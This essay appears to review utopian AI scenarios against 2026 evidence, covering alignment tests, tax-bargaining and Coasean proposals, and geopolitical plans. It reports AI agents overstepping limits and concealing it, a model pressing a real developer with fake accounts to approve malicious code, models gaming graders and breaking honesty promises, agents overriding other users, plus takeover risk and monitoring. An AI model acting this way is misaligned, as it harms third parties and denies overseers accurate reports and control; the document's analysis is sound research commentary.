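The denials matter whatever caused them, because people can correct only the mistakes they know about. The evaluation group METR keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It has 44 entries so far, and in 25 of them the agent both went beyond its task and concealed something. The list cannot show how common such cases are, because nobody knows how many million tasks went well over the same period.

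In the most serious test incident, the UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. It once used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the version they used lacked the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so the public would not ordinarily encounter this behaviour. But the model was working towards the goal it had been given, and it gave too little weight to the effects on other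 people.

Newer models behaved better in the same kind of test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Either could also explain the low rates in Gray Swan's table.

### Learning to please the grader

These explanations are hard to tell apart by watching a model. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might come to pursue high scores rather than what its developers intend, but it would behave identically to a model with the intended goals as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

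*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes will be rewarded. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run. They made two copies of a version and trained each on different invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to finish the work. A model that followed only its developers' wishes would do what the leadership preferred in both cases.

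The version from late in training usually did what it had learned the grader rewards. It broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A version from earlier in training broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time. The grader's influence, measured as the difference between the two rates, therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

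The team also tested choices with no moral content, such as whether to write a loop the way the grader prefers or in an equivalent way that users prefer. Across 14 coding tests, the model again sided with the grader more often as training progressed. Its choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

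The run contained no safety training, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning can produce, not how released products behave. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. The result still matters to anyone who hopes to fix a misaligned system by further training. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training might change only a model's beliefs about which behaviour is rewarded in which situation, not its preferences. A developer would then see the bad behaviour disappear and wrongly conclude that the correction had worked.

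Jack Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement without a number, but it deserves some weight because the team can closely examine what happens inside the models and Anthropic would prefer to report better results.

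Some training does carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. This is some reason to think that teaching a model why to behave well works better than training it on examples of good behaviour, though a test with fictional dilemmas is very different from the institutions of 2040.

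### Low risk, for now

Despite these findings, both Anthropic and an outside reviewer judge the present danger to be low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives that rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It acknowledges that it could be wrong, for instance if relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow, or if models recognise tests more often than it believes. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the rating has risen from "very low".

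METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed with the rating as their best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the models' safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they had access only to Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

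For utopian scenarios, the reviewers' reason matters more than their verdict, because every scenario in this group imagines AI far more capable than the models of July 2026, and limited capability was the main thing that made those models safe. That safeguard may disappear before 2040. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judges the catastrophic risk low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

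An optimist can still make a good case from the same evidence. The worst model in Gray Swan's table cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Of two Gemini 4 models that Google DeepMind released within a week of each other, one cheated more than twice as often as the other. If cheating were an unavoidable result of capability, the strongest models would cheat most, and they do not. The UK institute also concludes from its own tests that how much a model cheats depends largely on how its developer trained it. On this reading, misbehaviour is an engineering problem that developers can reduce with effort, and those who lag behind can copy the leaders. The case would be stronger if there were evidence that the best models still cheat less than others when they do not suspect a test.

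Paul Christiano, by contrast, told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. Christiano is a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, the method that made chatbots helpful. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

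The o3 experiment supports the mechanism that Christiano describes, but it is much weaker evidence for his date. A model that breaks a promise to finish a coding task is still far from being able to take power from people, and how soon a model could do so depends on how fast capabilities grow. Christiano and METR's reviewers do not necessarily disagree, because the reviewers judged the models of one summer and Christiano is describing later ones. If he is even roughly right, Amodei's condition will fail before most of the benefits arrive.

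### What a writer may assume

How much an author has to argue for depends on the kind of scenario. A thought experiment may assume alignment, as *Deep Utopia* does, as long as readers can see the assumption and the lesson doesn't depend on leaving "alignment" vague. Vagueness is a bigger problem for the tax story because it is about cooperation, and what a group of assistants will agree to depends on how much weight each gives to the interests of the other assistants' users.

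A forecast or recommendation can reasonably assume that assistants from the most careful developers will do familiar tasks as asked nearly all the time, and that developers' efforts make a large difference. It should also include some cheating and someone who is harmed by it.

Anyone who expects good behaviour to extend to new situations and much more capable systems needs to argue for it, and in 2026 the evidence is too mixed to support that argument. Developers keep releasing new models, and each may behave differently from the last, so one success at alignment may not be enough, although Altman's two-step plan makes it sound as if it would be. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five models in the UK institute's July results, while Mythos 5, from the same family, was the most aggressive model in the hacking test that went wrong.

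*Plan A* deals with this better by allowing ten years, but time helps only if researchers can recognise success. If a model that pursues high scores passes the same tests as one that pursues what its developers want, researchers could end ten years of improving test results as uncertain as they began. The plan therefore needs an argument that researchers will find ways to tell these two kinds of model apart. The experiment on o3 is an early example of what that might involve.

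Somebody has to decide how much an assistant should concede to strangers on its user's behalf, because more research will not settle the question. An individual user has a reason to prefer an assistant that concedes as little as possible.

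## Could personal AI assistants bargain their way to fair institutions?

In two of the six scenarios, personal AI assistants reach agreements that people could never have arranged by themselves. One is *April 15, 2040*, which the LessWrong contributor Nisan posted in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The other is Krier's, which he means as a serious alternative to much of today's regulation. But if users prefer assistants that concede as little as possible, one might expect millions of them to end in deadlock.

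### The tax agreement

In Nisan's story, AI has made tax fraud so easy that the tax authority cannot keep up, even with AI auditors. It offers a deal in which taxpayers promise to stop cheating, the authority promises not to prosecute past fraud, and Congress promises to keep tax rates reasonable. The deal takes effect only if 90% of the taxpayers in each tax bracket sign it. Without the deal, the assistant warns, the government will run out of revenue and collapse.

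The taxpayer gives in and signs after failing to find a way out. The assistant will try to get the taxpayer into the 10% who don't sign, but only one person in ten can be among them. The taxpayer can't sign and then cheat, because the assistant has to bind itself never to help with cheating, and its signature proves that it has. Switching to another assistant afterwards won't work either, because the signature comes with a copy of this year's return.

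Nisan calls the story a happy one because the deal is fair and leaves everyone better off than before. But a successful evader who signs will pay more tax than last year, and is better off only if the alternative is the collapse of the government. People who never cheated get nothing from the amnesty. The assistant rules out a tax cut in exchange for honesty, partly because Congress knows better than to reward people for breaking the law, but an amnesty also rewards them.

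The premise that fraud will outrun enforcement is doubtful too. Ynetnews' *Tax Authority to use AI to review all tax reports, chief says* quotes the head of Israel's tax authority, who expects AI to let his staff review every return instead of the present 4%. Greece already uses AI to detect tax evasion, including undeclared swimming pools, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*. Israel's expansion is still a plan, and reviewing a return doesn't guarantee finding the fraud in it. But the story depends on cheats staying well ahead of auditors, and so far both sides are getting better tools.

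If the premise is granted, the deal still has five key assumptions:

- Nearly every taxpayer has a loyal assistant that knows the taxpayer's real income.
- An assistant can prove to strangers that it will keep a promise.
- The owners of the strongest assistants accept a procedure that gives them no advantage.
- No group of taxpayers can do better by breaking away and making its own deal.
- The government keeps its word.

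The assistant's promise covers only what the assistant knows. A plumber who takes cash and never tells the assistant can sign the agreement and go on cheating. A commenter under the story raises much the same problem by asking how anyone would prove compliance, but sees less of a problem with the assistants themselves, because they could provide their source code. That would help a lot with an ordinary program, but a current AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would a contract, and the experiment on o3 showed how hard it is to infer a model's goals even from its behaviour.

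The government's side of the bargain is even weaker, because Congress offers only a promise that the next Congress can repeal, while every taxpayer's assistant provides what Nisan calls an airtight proof.

### One signature in a million

The assistant persuades the taxpayer partly by predicting that the count will come very close to 90%, so that this one signature will probably "make all the difference". This claim about probability is easy to check.

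Suppose a bracket contains a million taxpayers and each of them signs with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. One person's signature decides the outcome only if exactly 899,999 of the other 999,999 sign. For *n* taxpayers who each sign with probability *p*, the chance of landing exactly on the expected number is about

1 / √(2π*np*(1 − *p*))

With a million taxpayers and *p* = 0.9, this is 1/752, or about 0.13%. A taxpayer who could save $5,000 by fraud would have to value the government's survival at about $3.8 million to sign solely for the chance of deciding the outcome.

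Even 0.13% is a best case, because it requires the average probability of signing to match the threshold exactly. If each taxpayer signs with probability 0.901, the deal will almost certainly pass with signatures to spare, and the chance that one signature is decisive drops to about one in 200,000. If the assistant knows only that between 85% and 95% will sign, with every total equally likely, the chance is one in 100,000, because only one of the 100,000 possible totals makes the signature decisive.

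The assistant's claim can still be true if the assistants act together. They could choose exactly 900,000 people by lot and have each sign on condition that all the others do. Each person's signature would then be decisive, because a single refusal would leave only 899,999. This fits the story well, since most of the negotiation is over when the story opens and a one-in-ten chance of escaping is what a fair lottery would give.

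To divide themselves up like this, assistants that run on the same model and know the same facts need something that makes them choose differently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a small version of the problem, in which nine agents chose between two services that could together complete eight jobs. Groups whose members each received a different random number completed more jobs than groups whose members all received the same number, although both kinds of group chose each service at nearly the same rate. Even with the best possible probabilities, agents that choose independently complete only 7.4 of the eight jobs on average.

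A list with no spare names is also fragile. If each of the 900,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of dropping out, through death, a software fault or a change of heart, the chance that at least one does is 59%. A reserve list would help, but then a single refusal no longer stops the deal, and the taxpayer can again ask why their own signature is needed. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found a similar trade-off among AI agents that had to contribute enough in total to avoid a shared loss. Groups in which everyone gave exactly a fair share often failed when one member stopped contributing in the last round, while groups that had contributed more than they needed to could absorb the shortfall.

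The state could avoid the difficulty by making it less attractive not to sign. If 90% of taxpayers sign and file honestly, auditors can ignore them, so an authority able to review 4% of all returns could review 40% of the non-signers' returns. Each taxpayer would then have a selfish reason to sign, however many others did.

### Why would the strongest accept equality?

The taxpayer in the story has a better assistant than most people in the same bracket and asks whether that helps. It doesn't, because the assistants use a procedure that puts clever and less clever ones on an equal footing. The assistant explains that people with weaker assistants would never agree to a procedure that puts them at a disadvantage.

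But people often accept disadvantageous terms when the alternative is worse. In bargaining theory, what each side can demand depends on what it would get without a deal. Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total, and that without one the stronger party would have 40 and the weaker 10. If they split the gain of 50 equally, the stronger party ends up with 65 and the weaker with 35. The weaker party accepts the smaller share because 35 is better than 10. The stronger party would also do better with 50 than with no deal, but it has no reason to offer an even split.

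So the owners of weak assistants can insist on equality only if they can get by without a deal. It is unclear who could do that if the government would fall without one. A rich household might move its money abroad in time, but it also has more property that needs a government's protection.

Any group that makes up more than 10% of a bracket can block the agreement, and there are presumably enough owners of weaker assistants to do so if they act together. But if the owners of the strongest assistants make up less than 10%, the rest can reach the threshold without them. Those owners could then decline to enter the lottery and keep all the exemptions for themselves. The others could threaten to call off the deal unless everyone enters, but they would lose their government if they carried out the threat.

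People also have to notice a disadvantage before they can refuse it. For *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a one-week classified market for staff in its San Francisco office, with Claude agents representing both buyers and sellers. The 69 participants had $100 each, and an agent first interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and for how much. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger models negotiated better prices and that people with weaker agents did not realize they were losing out. This was a modest test, with colleagues trading small possessions, but the result went against Nisan's assumption.

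The story's treatment of breakaway groups has a similar gap. When the taxpayer proposes shifting the burden onto other brackets, the assistant replies that everyone wants the same and that competition would stop any one coalition from succeeding. Suppose three taxpayers must raise $300, decide the split by majority vote and start at $100 each. Ann and Ben agree to pay $75 each and leave Cal with $150. Cal then offers Ben a bill of $50, pays $100 himself and leaves Ann with $150. Ann can now make Cal a better offer, and so on without end. Competition does prevent any coalition from winning for good, but it doesn't protect the equal split any more than the other arrangements.

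The fair deal survives in the story because no bracket can push its taxes onto another unless 90% of the people who would pay more agree. This rule also lets each bracket hold out for better terms, so it can obstruct a fair deal too. Nisan does not explain who chose the rule, and a different one could have produced a different distribution of taxes.

### A promise the owner cannot undo

To sign, the assistant must commit never to break the agreement, "not even if you order me to." It gives up some of its corrigibility, because its owner can no longer overrule it on this one matter. A commenter under the story argues that the conflict between corrigibility and binding promises is general. If owners can always override their assistants, nobody can trust an assistant's promise more than they trust its owner, and much of the hoped-for cooperation disappears.

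Giving up corrigibility is risky while assistants still cheat on tasks and sometimes conceal it. An assistant that misunderstood its owner could bind them for life to a deal they never wanted. If millions of assistants ran on the same faulty model, they could all make this mistake at once.

Someone replying to the comment is "very nervous" about such an exception and suggests two ways around it. The first is escrow, in which people put money in a simple device that nobody can overrule and that pays out under fixed conditions. This binds only the money, so the assistant stays corrigible. For taxes, each person could leave a deposit and lose it if auditors found fraud. But if a fraud saves $10,000, has a one-in-five chance of discovery and carries no other penalty, the deposit must exceed $50,000 to deter it. Few people could spare that much. Somebody would also have to tell the device when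 fraud had occurred, but at the start of the story the authority can't find out.

The other suggestion is that assistants make commitments that last only as long as it takes to complete something like a purchase. This could work for the tax deal because the return is attached to the signature, so all the assistants could sign and file at once and be corrigible again a second later. The promise would cover only one year's return, so the government would have to win agreement again every April.

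Another commenter would keep the assistants corrigible but allow an override only if every human party to the agreement consents. Between two companies, this would work much like an ordinary contract, which the parties can cancel if both want to. With 900,000 signers, correction would be practically impossible because a single objector could block it. A court with the power to release or correct the assistants would be more practical, provided that people trusted it. Under another proposal, an assistant would obey its owner except when told to break the law. Its author recognizes that this could give too much power to whoever makes the laws, and that users might trick an assistant about which country it is in.

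If people signed the tax agreement each year and ordinary courts enforced it, they would keep most of the benefit, so the conflict with corrigibility is narrower than the objection implies. The conflict is harder to avoid when promises must last for decades and no court has authority over the parties, as between rival states. Competition may also make it worse, and one participant in the discussion asks whether people who use only the limited commitments could keep up with people whose assistants can promise anything. If they could not, they would have a reason to give up control they would rather keep.

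### Bargaining at a penny a deal

Unlike the tax deal, which is a single large bargain, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), an essay Krier wrote in a personal capacity, describes AI assistants continually striking millions of small bargains over noise, traffic, fumes and building plans.

The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory's smoke does $10 of harm a year to each of 10,000 neighbours, or $100,000 in all, and a filter would cost $60,000 a year. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory will install the filter, because that is cheaper than compensating them. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can pay for the filter themselves at $6 each a year, which leaves each of them $4 better off. As long as bargaining is free, the factory gets a filter in either case, and no regulator has to order it.

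Few people would spend an afternoon negotiating over $10. Economists call the effort of finding the other parties, agreeing on terms and enforcing them *transaction costs*. Krier argues that governments resort to blunt rules because these costs are too high for people to settle such conflicts themselves. Officials who write the rules cannot know what each household cares about, but an assistant could. Krier thinks a negotiation that now takes $10,000 in legal fees might one day cost pennies.

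In his main example, a family has a child with asthma, so their assistant sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter the street. A delivery company's agent either pays what Krier calls a "clean air fee" or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, everyone's assistants drop the price at once. In another example, a factory plans to increase its emissions, and the assistants of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition to name a common price. People in a poor neighbourhood could hardly organise such a coalition today.

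Krier extends the idea to government. Citizens' assistants would take part in policy debates on their behalf, and could delegate a citizen's say on a given subject to someone that citizen trusts. He returns to this proposal in his July 2026 sketch. He would keep the state to run the courts and enforce contracts. It would also forbid catastrophic acts, because nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen.

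*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, also predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs, but argues that the outcome depends on whether the agents work within one company's platform or across several. Obadia (2026) has set out a research programme for the UK government agency ARIA based on agents that faithfully represent people, negotiate for them and check that others keep their agreements.

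### Wealth, bluffing and privacy

Coase's argument shows that the filter gets installed, but it doesn't show that the right people pay for it. Either the factory or the neighbours pay the $60,000, depending on who held the right at the start. Krier accepts this. He calls the choice of starting rights a constitutional one, and he would begin with the rights that centuries of law have established and leave changes to democratic politics. So in his scheme much of the fairness has to come from institutions that exist before the bargaining.

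Fair starting rights would not be enough, because poor people sell theirs cheaply. Krier gives the example of a farmer who sells pollution rights to a factory because he needs cash now. The same would happen in Krier's truck example. Suppose parents on one street would accept $2 for each diesel truck and parents on a richer street would want $20, though the children on both streets have equally bad asthma. All the trucks would use the poorer street. The parents there have agreed and are better off by their own judgement, but their children breathe the fumes.

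Krier proposes vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power, so that everyone has a competent assistant. That would help with unequal skill but not with unequal need for money. His second kind of negotiation, in which each person has one vote regardless of wealth, is a better answer. He would use it for matters such as the character of a neighbourhood and keep prices for commercial matters such as delivery routes. Diesel fumes outside a child's bedroom arguably belong to both categories, so somebody has to decide which kind of negotiation applies.

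People can also lie about what they want. When a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each owner has a reason to demand far more than they would accept. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which owners privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for all. He argues that owners then do best by answering honestly, because an inflated figure might prevent the deal and would not increase their payment.

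That isn't true of the owner whose figure sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. The lowest equal payment that satisfies them all is $30,000 each, or $90,000 in total. If the third owner enters $45,000 instead, the total rises to $135,000, and a developer willing to pay $150,000 will still accept. The bluff earns that owner an extra $15,000. It is a gamble because the owner doesn't know the developer's limit, but it may well be a good one.

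A better-designed rule can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, in general no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Faster negotiators do not change that result, because the obstacle is the information each side hides from the other, not the time or effort of negotiating.

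Krier's other remedy is to tax people on the price they claim. With a 1% annual tax, an owner who values a house at $10 million to block a development would owe $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge a retired couple $20,000 a year if they truly would not leave their home for less than $2 million.

Krier relies on two techniques to protect privacy. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and differential privacy adds random noise to totals so that they reveal little about any individual. Both are useful, but prices can also reveal private information. If one house suddenly demands much more money from diesel trucks, the neighbours can guess that someone there is ill. In another of his examples, a health insurer's agent examines a customer's eating habits and offers a discount for buying less sugar. Once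 most healthy eaters have taken the discount, the insurer can infer that people who refused to share their data probably eat less healthily.

The scheme depends on the assistant's loyalty to its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals": developers, platforms or advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. Krier expects competition to solve this, because users will abandon an assistant that serves them badly. But that works only if users can tell when they are being served badly, and the people who lost out in Anthropic's market could not tell.

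Readers raised further objections on the blog of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay. One worries that the owner of a much stronger agent could cheat the payment system, so a world of contracts would still favour the rich. Another argues that some transaction costs are useful because people who bear them show they are serious. AI has already made it very easy to send tailored job applications, and this reader thinks that has made it harder to match people with jobs.

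### What happened when agents had to share

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 tested how groups of current models work together, though nobody has tested a negotiation among a million assistants. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave agents 77 scenarios in which several users wanted more of something than was available. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers queued to merge code before a deadline, patients sought appointments in a full clinic calendar, and groups of friends or travellers shared a food order or booking. In some runs a single agent served all the users. In others each user had a separate agent, and the agents could usually message each other.

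The separate agents did worse in every setting. The table gives average results for two Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, the best possible result is booking the urgent patient in time and rebooking the displaced patient.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
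| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

Each agent was capable of the tasks, but together they failed in several ways. As the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents often finalised a group order before reading the message that contained the request. In the runs with group orders and bookings, at least one agent overrode another user's request 65–77% of the time, depending on the model. In more than half of the Claude models' runs on those tasks, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person. However, the judge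 was Opus 5, one of the two models under test, and nobody checked its judgements against human opinion.

In the computing-budget scenario, agents running on OpenAI's GPT models or Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it. Judging a bargaining system only by total output might therefore reward assistants for ignoring each other's users.

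These results somewhat weaken Krier's case, since a single planner beat the separate representatives, but they do not refute it. His main objection to planners is that they cannot know what each person wants, and in these scenarios the users told the single agent what they wanted. The groups were also tiny compared with the number of people in a tax bracket, and the agents had no agreed procedure like the one in Nisan's story.

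Procedures made a large difference. When Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, success with Opus 5 rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. For group orders, they reran Claude runs that had failed. Opus 5 honoured the request in 46% of plain reruns, and in 73% when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the computing budget, adding an agent to direct the others improved results in groups of every size. The researchers, not the agents, introduced all of these rules, and they warn that such solutions may be unavailable in systems that arise on their own.

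Separate agents can do badly even when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treatment cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so treating enough of them would exceed the budget. The researchers wanted to see which goal the models would give up.

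The study compared one agent working alone with a team of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models did not reliably have wider or narrower gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

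Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix it if they noticed it was missing sick patients. The single agents' average advantage across the five models was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 after accounting for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task, and the study covers only Claude models.

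Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most dependable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and authorized to change anyone's work. In Nisan's story, each assistant answers to one taxpayer, and none is responsible for whether the whole agreement is fair or raises enough revenue. A country that wanted an agent with that responsibility would have to decide who appoints it and whom it may overrule.

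## Who governs, and what keeps the powerful in check?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project each propose who should hold authority over whole countries. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to build powerful AI first and set the terms on which others get it. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the United States and China hold each other back for a decade, then let AI systems make the final call on a few decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons. Both proposals require powerful people to give up an advantage they could have used, and most of the criticism is about why they would.

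### A coalition of democracies

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect the same for peace and democracy, because autocrats benefit from better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines away from its adversaries. The group would use its lead to become militarily superior and offer to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries access to civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accepted, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too would rather take the benefits than compete with a stronger opponent.

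Amodei also hopes AI will improve government within countries. Courts have to apply vague standards such as "reasonable", and two judges may rule differently on the same facts. He thinks AI could make the law more impartial because it can make fuzzy judgements in a repeatable way, though he does not suggest replacing judges. A repeatable system is also easier to check, since an auditor can submit the same case twice and change only the defendant's race. He also imagines an AI assistant that explains to each citizen what the government owes them and helps them get it.

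However, better administration does not restrain the people in charge. A dictator could offer the same benefits assistant and become more popular by doing so. Amodei's scheme relies for restraint on the coalition's members being democracies, so they have to stay democratic while they acquire overwhelming power. He addresses this danger in "The Adolescence of Technology", where he includes democratic governments and AI companies among those who might abuse powerful AI, and calls for firm limits on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda.

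The coalition's lead must also last long enough to be useful. The critic's essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and points out that China is ahead in batteries, drones, robots and electricity. Eight months is very little time to turn better models into military superiority and bring most of the world into the coalition, unless AI speeds up its own development so much that a few months become decisive. Meanwhile, an adversary that expects to end up permanently weaker has a reason to sabotage the leader's data centres.

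Amodei says little about how this period would go. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, complains that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth as *Plan A*, and the proposals he links to include a later policy essay by Amodei. Larsen co-wrote *Plan A* with five others, but his complaint is fair. *Plan A* describes what happens each year, which makes its weak points easier to find.

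### Plan A, year by year

As the story begins, companies are racing to build superintelligence, and the US government cannot slow them down without letting China get ahead. In 2029, after several alarming AI incidents, the president proposes joint regulation to China, and China agrees. Each country keeps its own regulator and can check what the other's companies are doing.

Kokotajlo explains the deal's four principles in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. One of them, *buying time*, aims to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AIs do the research that produces better AIs and progress accelerates out of control. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, progress would continue at closer to its historical pace, and superintelligence would arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years.

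Under *research transparency*, companies publish how they train their models but keep customers' conversations private. This lets outsiders see what values a company is putting into its AIs. *Broad diffusion* means that other companies and countries can catch up with the leaders, so that no chief executive or president has sole control of highly capable AIs. Kokotajlo thinks broad diffusion follows largely from the first two principles.

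The fourth principle, *reversibility*, deals with a danger that the other three create. The world keeps building chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The governments therefore agree that the data centres built since the deal will be destroyed if it fails. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

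In the early 2030s, existing companies keep training and selling AI under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. Other countries join and receive data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers".

Around 2035, the governments stop raising the limit, at roughly the level of the best human experts. Guarded data centres and constant monitoring are meant to contain AIs that nobody yet fully trusts. The economy still grows so fast that growth could upset the balance of power. In Alexander's example, the United States grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. The ratio between their economies rises by a quarter every year, and after ten years it is about nine times what it was. The two countries cap their growth to prevent this. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs,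 and most people live on a citizen's dividend. Kokotajlo expects the political factions of the 2020s to have been destroyed and rebuilt around new disputes.

In Alexander's story, governments hand the AIs what he calls the "sovereignty layer" around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned. The American president and the Chinese leader still make everyday policy, but if one of them attempts a coup or orders a nuclear strike for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this timing is only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them that long.

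The story stipulates that only the United States always chooses wisely, so the plan is a serious test of whether China would cooperate, but it cannot show that an American president would. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the resulting charge of "selective optimism" at length in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

### Would China sign, and would the deal hold?

In the plan, China is losing the race in 2029, so it has a strong motive to accept an enforced tie. The critic doubts that a confident, rising power would think it was losing, especially if it were only eight months behind. One co-author concedes in reply that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the deal depend more on the United States using good judgement, which the plan assumes it will.

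A reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan objects that Xi Jinping and the people around him would decide whether China signs a treaty, and a deal that made ordinary Chinese citizens rich might leave those leaders with less power over them. The reader notes that the scenario treats the US president, Congress and the companies as separate actors but has no such detail for China. Another participant answers that losing the race would be even worse for Chinese leaders, since they might lose their power or their lives. This argument holds only if they believe superintelligence is close, and the same participant thinks they currently see AI as just another important economic and military technology.

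After signing, the two countries would need a way to settle disagreements. The critic's essay quotes an episode set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Such AI would be very valuable, but inspectors who approve a model before its release could not know what it might learn later. Chinese regulators see no problem and American regulators want a ban, so the president telephones Xi: "They bargain and threaten. They yell at each other." Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. More generally, the countries ban whatever a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe.

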